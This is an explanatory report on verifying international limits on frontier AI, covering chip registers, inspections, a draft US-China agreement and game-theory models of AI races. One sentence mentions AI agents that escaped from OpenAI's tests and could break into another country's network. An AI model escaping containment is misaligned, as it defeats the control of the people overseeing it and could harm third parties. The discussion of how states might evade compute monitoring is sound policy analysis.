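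Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every chip. Suppose a banned run uses 2,000 of the 10,000 chips in a data centre. If an inspector picks 20 chips at random, the chance that none of them was used in the run is 0.8 to the power of 20, or about 1 percent.

Later researchers have added other checks and studied how a country might get around them.

| Check | What it can detect | What it exposes to the inspecting side | State in late 2026 |
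|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Chips missing from a country's declared total | How much computing power the country has, and where | Sellers have records, but there is no international register |
| Data centre inspection | Chips that someone has added, moved or replaced | The site's layout and security | No international inspections |
| Evidence of what chips computed | Banned training at a declared site | Models, data and code, unless the method conceals them | Some parts exist, but none is proven against a determined state |
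| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and false declarations | Anything the staff know | Methods are ready, but there is no international programme |
| National intelligence | Undeclared sites, purchases and projects | Anything an agency can find out | In use |

A register of chips gives inspectors a number to check, as the missile lists did under the INF Treaty, and they can compare it with factory shipments. Chips sold before tracking began are harder to account for. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of tracking and enforcement methods, covers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether someone could use consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors to break an agreement.

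A rival could also use a register to find sites to attack. Scher and colleagues want countries to gather their chips into fewer sites, partly so that others could disable the chips more easily if a country broke the agreement. A government that fears an attack may refuse to gather its chips for the same reason. Coe and Vaynman described this trade-off in arms control.

Inspectors could start by monitoring everything that enters or leaves a data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates doing this jointly as highly feasible within two years, because existing fences and cameras would probably be enough if both sides could watch them. Cameras inside would show whether anyone had moved or replaced chips, but not what the chips were doing.

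*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes three technical ways to check whether an operator is keeping the rules. Chips could log their own activity, network taps could copy the data passing between them, or sensors could measure their power use. With sensors, the operator would declare every job, and inspectors would compare the measured power use with an estimate of what those jobs should have used. Unexplained consumption would suggest a hidden job. To protect secrets, a small computer cluster that both sides had vetted and secured could do the analysis and report only whether the operator had kept the rules.

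Some chips already have security features that could support such logs. But Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around all three methods until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip controls that resist covert tampering by a capable state. Until then, inspectors would have to stay on site, or operators would have to switch off any chips that nobody could check.

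Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests copying the US financial regulator, which offers informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to informants and their families. A state could still staff a secret project with a few loyal people, and as AI does more of the research, fewer people will know enough to report it.

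Intelligence agencies don't need the other side's permission to look for new data centres, chip purchases and hiring. But a government may be unable to prove a breach to others without revealing how it found out.

Several weak checks can add up to a strong one. If three independent checks each had a 50 percent chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one would catch it is 87.5 percent. Real checks are not fully independent, because a small loyal team could defeat both interviews and whistleblower programmes.

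### What different limits would require

How much inspectors need to see depends on what the agreement forbids.

| Limit | What inspectors must establish | Effect of better algorithms | Effect of smuggled chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training computation | No run used more than the permitted number of operations | Permitted runs produce stronger models each year | A hidden data centre can exceed the cap |
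| Halt to new large runs | No large training run is under way | Small runs achieve what large ones used to | A hidden data centre can keep training |
| Ban on AI improving AI | No model is doing AI research | The research needs fewer chips | Even a handful of chips is useful |

A cap on training computation is easy to define, but better algorithms weaken it. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. Sixteen H100 chips would take about two years to train a model using 10²⁴ operations. After three years of progress at that rate, they could train an equally capable model in about four weeks. The cap would have to fall by two-thirds every year to keep ability constant, and eventually inspectors would have to worry about home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's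 language models, reduced the computation needed by about as much as two years of normal progress.

Smuggled chips defeat a cap more directly. Intelligence agencies might miss a thousand hidden H100s, which could perform 10²⁴ operations in under two weeks. Even a register that covered 99 percent of the world's chips would provide little assurance if the remaining 1 percent were in one building.

A halt is somewhat easier to check than a cap at declared sites, because inspectors only have to distinguish training from the ordinary use of finished models, without counting operations. With the methods of 2025, training needs much more traffic between chips than use does, so slow cables could prevent training while still allowing use. But the parties would still have to define a "large" run, so a halt has much the same weaknesses as a cap. A halt on training also would not stop people from getting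 better results from an old model through better prompts.

A ban on AI improving AI is the hardest to check, because a model designing a better training method looks from outside much like one writing software for a bank. Inspectors would have to read the instructions people gave the models, which would reveal far more than a count of chips. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought existing models were too weak for this to matter much, but AI has since taken on a growing share of the leading companies' research. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research is a small limit of this kind. Embedded evaluators could check such a limit inside one company, but a rival government would have much less evidence.

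AI research can also be done with few chips. Scher cites a finding that developers used the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips for about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. But a secret project would have to test its ideas at full scale, because many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, and those tests would be easier to detect.

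Scher guesses that making such research a crime would cut the total effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level. At 10 percent, if progress slowed in proportion, a threefold gain in efficiency would take ten years instead of one. But the threat of prison would do less to stop a small group using many copies of an AI model as its researchers, because it deters people and not models.

### The draft agreement of November 2025

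Scher and colleagues would combine a cap on training compute with restrictions on research. Their draft bans new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations and further training of existing models that uses more than 10²³. New runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who could examine the code and data. Smaller runs would need no approval. The cap is below the amount used to train DeepSeek-V3, and between 50 and 100 models already exceeded it in mid-2025. People could keep using those models, many of which anyone can download.

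Within 120 days, each country would register every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and place it under monitoring. The country would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips.

The United States and China would run the agreement through a council that decides by consensus. Each could therefore veto a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, even one on its own territory. The Soviet Union had a similar power to block investigations of its biological weapons programme. If the council approved an inspection, the host country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in.

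A country suspected of a breach would have five days to explain itself. The council could then demand more monitoring, make the country give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, a party with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could sabotage or bomb the facilities without the council's approval, and the other parties would promise not to retaliate. This is dangerous because either government could block an inspection of its own sites, and a country that cannot get an inspection may have to rely on its own intelligence to decide whether to attack. The draft would be safer if it removed the power to block inspections.

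These powers also cover countries outside the agreement. The gas declaration of 1899 released its parties from their promises if an outsider joined a war. Under this draft, the parties would stay bound. They would refuse to sell AI chips to outsiders and could attack their superintelligence projects.

The authors admit that their plan would sacrifice useful AI and the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, risk leaks of sensitive information, and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they think racing to superintelligence is worse, and they argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify the plan. Someone who puts the chance far lower could reasonably reject it. The authors also concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement, and that its numerical limits are best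 guesses.

### What the limits are for and when they should end

The draft has no expiry date. It suggests lifting the limits once alignment research has a record of success over several years, experts agree that its methods work, governments can control misuse, and a cautious AI project exists under global monitoring. It says this could take decades.

Earlier treaties offer little guidance on when a slowdown should end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined agreements on arms and the environment, from the Washington naval treaty to the Paris climate agreement. None specified what would show that it had achieved its purpose and could end. Their terms on ending dealt mainly with countries that wanted to leave early. Countries limiting AI would need clearer conditions, because they would be postponing large benefits and would want to know when they could have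 them.

The parties would first have to agree on what they were afraid of. If they fear AI escaping human control, success in alignment research might be enough to justify lifting the limits. If they fear engineered pandemics or mass unemployment, they would need other safeguards too.

Finke judges possible conditions for ending the limits by how well they track the danger, whether everyone can verify them, how much freedom they leave each country, and whether they have worked before. A fixed date is easy to verify but has no connection to the danger. Progress in safety research tracks the danger better, but countries could argue about it for years. A period without AI accidents is easier to confirm, but someone who wanted the limits to continue could cause an accident on purpose. An accident-free period would also be weak evidence that more powerful models would be safe.

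Finke therefore recommends limits that last five years while a new organisation works out conditions for relaxing them. If the parties could not agree on its proposals by then, they could extend the limits for two years or end the agreement. A country could leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, such as an outsider preparing to catch up. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre is about four months, so an outsider that had just started building would probably not finish before the notice ran out.

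The 2025 draft requires a departing country to give 12 months' notice and to give up or disable its large groups of chips before it leaves. Finke mainly worries that an outsider could overtake parties still bound by the limits, while Scher and colleagues mainly want to stop a country from leaving in order to race.

The proposals also differ in what happens if the parties cannot agree. Finke's limits lapse unless the parties extend them, so a country that wants to race can end them by refusing. The limits in the 2025 draft continue unless the whole council agrees to change them, so one member can keep them in place after the danger has passed.

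Ending a slowdown suddenly would bring its own risk, because the parties' computing power could keep growing while the slowdown lasted. If it doubled every six months, as Gan (2026) assumes in *Agreements Have a Clock*, they would have about 1,000 times as much after five years. Raising the cap in steps, as Finke prefers, would reduce this risk. So would limiting chip production, which the 2025 draft allows the council to do.

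### Would slowing down hand China the lead?

The strongest American objection to slowing down is that China would take the lead. Scher and colleagues themselves estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. If advanced AI brings lasting military and economic power, an authoritarian government with the best models could be a greater danger than the United States racing to build them. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) notes that Amodei also thinks the need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down, and that he considers the more ambitious forms of global agreement unlikely.

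The American lead may now be shorter than six months. In July 2026, Finke used an estimate of about seven months. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap between open and closed models in cybersecurity at six to seven months. In December, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. These comparisons cover only released models, and American companies have stronger ones they have not released, so the American lead may be longer than the comparisons suggest.

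Supporters of a slowdown can answer that it need not outlast the lead. Anthropic's six-week training delay would fit within three months. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days might fit too, but by the AI Futures Project's estimates it would delay some milestones by more than three months.

A leader that stops may stay ahead for longer than its current lead, because followers learn partly from the leader and have less left to learn from it as they catch up. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Gan took the 12 months from the AI Futures Project's judgement, so the example illustrates the effect but is not evidence of its size. The extra time depends on the leader protecting its models from theft. The leader can use up its lead only once, and must then speed up again or have an agreement in place.

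The United States could also pause first to start negotiations, as Kennedy did with nuclear tests in 1963. Negotiators initialled a treaty 45 days later, well within a three-month American lead in AI, but they had been discussing a test ban for years and did not need inspectors to verify it. AI negotiators would have neither advantage. By pausing, China would also give up a chance to overtake the United States, while the Soviet Union gave up little in 1963. The United States could limit the risk by setting a short pause with a fixed end date and extending it only if China also stopped.

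### What China has said, and the incident hotline

Chinese leaders have supported talks on AI but have not offered to slow down. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the two countries needed to work together to develop AI and improve its governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a narrower aim of keeping AI models away from "nonstate actors", as quoted in Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Both governments could achieve that without slowing their own AI development.

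Chinese scholars disagree about how much cooperation is possible. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argued for practical cooperation alongside competition, and found it remarkable that the two countries had gone more than two years without an official AI dialogue. Researchers at Fudan University were more sceptical in June. They pointed out that there were no common verification standards or independent verifiers, and that the US Defense Department had just agreed to put AI from eight companies on its classified networks, which makes American development harder to check. They also expected several generations of models to appear while governments negotiated.

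Suspicion of American motives could make an offer to pause less effective. Before Xi's visit to Washington in September, Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought the Trump administration wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. Anyone who believes that could see an American pause as a sign of weakness or an attempt to hold China back.

In a modest agreement at the September summit, the two governments said they would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Xi said AI must develop under human control, according to Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026).

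If AI agents like those that escaped from OpenAI's tests broke into a Chinese network, American officials could use the channel to explain quickly that it was an accident and not an attack. The channel does not limit what either country builds, but it could later carry information that a slowdown would need. Scher and colleagues suggest building up to their agreement in stages. In one early stage, the two governments would notify each other before major training runs and exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential systems. The governments announced no such exchanges in September.

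## Autumn 2026: mathematical models of when AI rivals slow down

Notices of training runs and exchanges of reports would tell the United States and China more about each other's AI. But in one of the first mathematical models of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a disaster can become more likely as teams learn more about their own and each other's abilities. Models that economists published in 2026, however, mostly favour openness.

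### Knowing how close the race is

In the 2013 model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's ability is a random number between 0 and µ, and each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, ability minus safety, wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster worth 0 to everyone. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser, where e measures the enmity between teams. For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

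| What each team knows | µ = 2, e = 1 | µ = 0.5, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, not even its own | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own ability | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% |

When everyone's ability is public, the most capable team always wins, but it has to cut safety if another team is close behind. Its safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If e is 1 and the lead is 0.2, the safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own safety enough to win. Teams that don't know anyone's ability, including their own, can't tell when a race is close, so they have less reason to take this risk.

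Ignorance is always safest in this model, but the right-hand column shows that partial knowledge can be less safe than full knowledge when enmity is low and ability matters little compared with risk-taking. Armstrong and colleagues also warned that secrecy could make it harder for teams to trust each other and reach agreements. Their model leaves out agreements, because each team chooses its safety level once and can't respond to the others.

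### Two firms that can respond

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can watch each other and change speed in response. Each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is its speed added up over time, so one unit of capability equals a year of full-speed development. Safety, meaning the state of alignment research or society's readiness, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

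A disaster can happen only while the leading firm's capability is above the safety line. It would end both firms' profits for good, and the risk may grow with the distance above the line. The risk continues during a pause until safety catches up. A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if both advance equally. The firms care about a disaster only because it would end their profits, so firms that also cared about the harm to other people would slow down more readily.

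The racing strategy is to develop at full speed whatever happens. Under the pacing strategy, two firms that are level with each other race up to the safety line, then advance along it at speed g. If they are a little above the line, they pause until safety catches up. A firm that has fallen behind races to draw level, and the leader decides when, if ever, to wait for it.

Suppose the risk above the line is a constant λ a year, and both firms are level with safety. If both pace, their profits grow at g(α − β) a year without risk. If both race, profits grow at α − β, but a disaster can end them. With a discount rate of r, a profit that starts at 1 a year is worth:

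- 1/(r − g(α − β)) if both pace;
- 1/(r + λ − (α − β)) if both race.

Pacing is worth at least as much when the annual risk, λ, is at least (1 − g)(α − β). If g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.1, the two firms jointly prefer pacing once λ reaches 5 percent. The discount rate does not affect this comparison.

### When each firm decides alone

The firms may act differently on their own than they would if they chose together, so Fudenberg and Koh looked for strategies that neither firm would want to abandon, given the other's. They found two cutoffs. In the example column, α is 0.3 and β is 0.2.

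| Yearly risk | In the example | Which strategies are stable |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 5% | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | 5% to 15% | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 15% | Pacing only |

The lower cutoff is also the threshold for joint preference. A firm that races alone from the safety line faces the same risk as in a joint race and earns at least as much, so it won't accept less than the joint-race payoff. Even a threat to race forever after any breach cannot sustain pacing below this cutoff. If the risk grows with distance from safety, the cutoffs apply to an "effective" risk, the constant rate that would make racing equally valuable.

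The upper cutoff is higher because a firm loses more by slowing alone than by slowing with its rival. A firm that follows the safety line for a year instead of racing gives up 1 − g units of capability, which is half a unit in the example. Its later profits fall by about 15 percent if it does this alone, but by only about 5 percent if its rival gives up the same amount. At a risk of 10 percent a year, avoiding a year of danger saves about a tenth of expected future profits, which is enough to justify the smaller loss but not the larger one. This middle region is therefore an assurance game, in which each firm wants to pace if its rival paces and to race if its rival races.

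A firm that is level or behind would have even less reason to slow alone, because its rival would push the frontier above the safety line anyway. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a firm slightly ahead follows the safety line until its rival catches up. If the rival then keeps racing, the first firm ends up about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced from the start.

Pacing also requires the leader to let its rival catch up, which the leader may dislike. The two then continue together at the safe speed, whereas Anthropic's promise to delay lapses once its lead is no longer significant.

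Firms can adopt the pacing strategy too late for it to prevent a race. With a risk of 10 percent a year and a discount rate of 15 percent, two evenly matched firms above the safety line would pause if safety could catch up within about 3.2 years. If catching up took longer, both would race even under the pacing strategy, because a long pause would make them give up growth while the danger continued.

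Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs in the example fall from 5 and 15 percent to 2 and 6 percent, so only pacing is stable at a risk of 10 percent. Public money for safety research could therefore change what competing firms want to do, as well as make their products safer.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker result. In its model, a catastrophe harms the winner and loser equally, so the harm cancels out of their decisions and they race however large it is. This is the "others will" argument in mathematical form. If someone is bound to build the system, the danger gives nobody a reason to let a rival go first. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can prevent the danger because a rival may respond to one firm's restraint by holding back too.

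### Hidden progress

To represent internal models that rivals cannot see, Fudenberg and Koh added a delay of L years before a new model becomes public, earns money and creates risk. A firm that secretly abandons pacing can race for L years before its rival notices, which gives it a lead of (1 − g)L. The rival then races too but cannot close the gap, so the firm that cheated earns higher profits until a disaster happens.

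Pacing can withstand much more secrecy when the risk is higher. In the running example, with a discount rate of 15 percent and a yearly risk of 5.5 percent, pacing is stable with a delay of up to six months. The limit rises to about a year at a risk of 6 percent and almost six years at 10 percent. Above 15 percent, pacing is stable whatever the delay. Secrecy therefore undermines pacing most when firms are only just willing to pace.

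Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting an embedded evaluator such as METR track their internal progress. To shorten the delay before rivals learn of that progress, the evaluator would have to tell them about models the firm has not released. Transluce's terms at OpenAI rule out such disclosure.

This is consistent with the 2013 result because information is used differently in the two models. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how close the race is and can use that only to decide how much safety to give up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn whether a rival is still pacing and can respond to a breach. An evaluator that reported only whether a company was within an agreed limit might give rivals the information they need to respond without revealing exactly how far ahead or behind the company was.

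Openness can still do harm when firms doubt each other. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei agreed with Hassabis that it would be better if everyone slowed down, but said that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes that exchange and models firms that cannot restart once they stop. Each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops, and if the rival does stop, the firm learns of it only after a random delay.

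In one case they plot, each firm gives its rival only about an 8 percent chance of being willing to stop. Measured in years, the results change as the average delay shortens:

| Average delay before a rival learns of a stop | Result |
|---|---|
| More than about 2.3 years | Stopping together is stable, and so is racing forever |
| About 7 months to 2.3 years | Willing firms race forever |
| Less than about 7 months | Stopping first can pay, and willing firms are less likely to race forever |

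In the middle row, each firm gets news of the other quickly enough to be tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped, but too slowly for stopping first to be worthwhile. The example assumes an extreme risk, about a 63 percent chance of disaster in the first year of racing, so the pattern is more informative than the dates. The pattern suggests that a modest improvement in monitoring could disrupt an informal understanding, and that a large one could make a better agreement possible.

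### Three companies and a prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much risk a slowdown would remove in a model of three companies. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers, and the share it chooses for capability research stays fixed. A company that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company wipes out the future earnings of all three.

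When the three companies race, each puts half its computing power into capability research, and they finish in 18 months. When they coordinate, all three adopt the same research share, 0.06 percent, which maximises their joint payoff, and they finish in 69 months. They can finish with so small a share because computing power doubles every six months. The table gives the chance of catastrophe over the whole period.

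| | 5% of computing power on safety | 25% on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Companies race for the prize | 75.0% | 53.6% |
| Companies decide separately, but speed wins no prize | 11.8% | 8.2% |
| Companies coordinate | 5.8% | 4.1% |

In Gan's model, forcing every racing company to spend 25 percent on safety lowers the risk from 75.0 to 53.6 percent. The risk would fall further if the companies did not respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent, which leaves nothing for customers. Combining coordination with the larger safety share lowers the risk to 4.1 percent, but coordination alone achieves nearly all of that reduction. The White House Accord would not slow the race in this model because it sets no limit on speed.

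Two incentives make the companies race. Each company counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, and each can take the prize from the others by finishing sooner. Together, these incentives mean that a racing company accepts another month's delay only if the delay removes 33 times as much danger as coordinated companies would require. Removing the prize for speed closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and coordination if that change is made first, but only 39 percent if each company already counts the full danger of its own research. The percentages differ because the two incentives multiply each other, so the effect of removing one depends on whether the other is still present.

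If one company alone cuts its research to the coordinated level, its rivals cut theirs only part of the way, from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, about 27 percent of the reduction the same rule would achieve if it bound every company. This gives limited support to Amodei's hope that one company can lead by example. However, the rivals in the model slow down because their chances of winning have changed, whereas Amodei expects them to copy a practice that attracts staff.

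Complete openness about research would be as effective as a common rule. If all three companies published every capability finding immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own contribution. But real companies publish late and keep some findings private, and what they publish also helps foreign rivals.

### The assumptions behind the numbers

Gan took the 75 percent and the 18 months as assumptions from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, and set the strength of the contest so that they would choose that share. In the model, a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. The results therefore show what a rule would do to a race with this assumed speed and danger, but they are not evidence that the real race is like that.

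Even under the much milder assumption of a 25 percent risk at full speed, coordination still lowers the risk to 3.8 percent. If the risk at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, or the whole period lasts less than about 13 months, the companies don't choose the assumed research share at any contest strength.

The benefit of slowing depends even more on what companies learn while they wait. Gan assumes that a year of safety research, at the 5 percent share, cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64 percent. If companies learned nothing while waiting, delay would only prolong their exposure to the danger, and even coordinated companies would not slow down. The model also leaves out income from customers during the race, and that income might make a slow approach more attractive.

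### What the models leave out

Fudenberg and Koh's models include only two firms, so they cannot show how a third or fourth would change a slowdown. In Gan's model, two racing companies spend 11 percent of their computing power on capability research, three spend 50 percent and four spend 95 percent. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. It also finds that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Both models suggest that an agreement becomes more valuable, but harder to organise, as more companies reach the frontier.

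Roussel and colleagues model a race between two states, which want more than profit. A safe win is worth 1 to a state and a safe loss 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose the states are evenly matched, a catastrophe is worth 0, and racing alone would give a state a 73 percent chance of winning. A joint moratorium is then stable if W is below about 0.47. If the technology is so unpredictable that racing alone raises the chance of winning only to 57 percent, the moratorium is stable even when W is 1. Either state therefore gains less by racing when a little extra speed has less effect on who wins.

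Inspectors also make mistakes and cost money. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan models two countries and sets the value of joint restraint at 2.5, a successful secret breakout at 3.2 and an open race at 1. With these values, a 32 percent chance of catching a breakout in time is enough to deter it. But computing power keeps growing during a pause, so the time the lagging country needs to catch up shrinks from 12 months at the start to under 6 months two years later.

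Inspectors therefore have to work faster as the pause goes on, and after about 19 months inspections cost more than either country gains from restraint. If inspections cost half as much, the pause could last about 32 months. If they cost twice as much, no agreement would be possible even at the start. If the lagging country had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months even at the beginning of the pause, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The payoffs and costs are illustrative, and the model leaves out the military secrets that inspections might expose.

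The models also assume that rivals agree on how large the danger is, but real rivals do not. In the two-firm example, a firm that puts the yearly risk at 10 percent wants to pace if its rival does, while one that puts it at 3 percent would rather race. Better inspection would not change the second firm's mind, because it disagrees about the size of the risk. The firms must also agree on where the safety line is. Anthropic could not settle whether its own models had crossed its biological-weapons threshold, so two careful companies could easily disagree about whether they had crossed a shared line.
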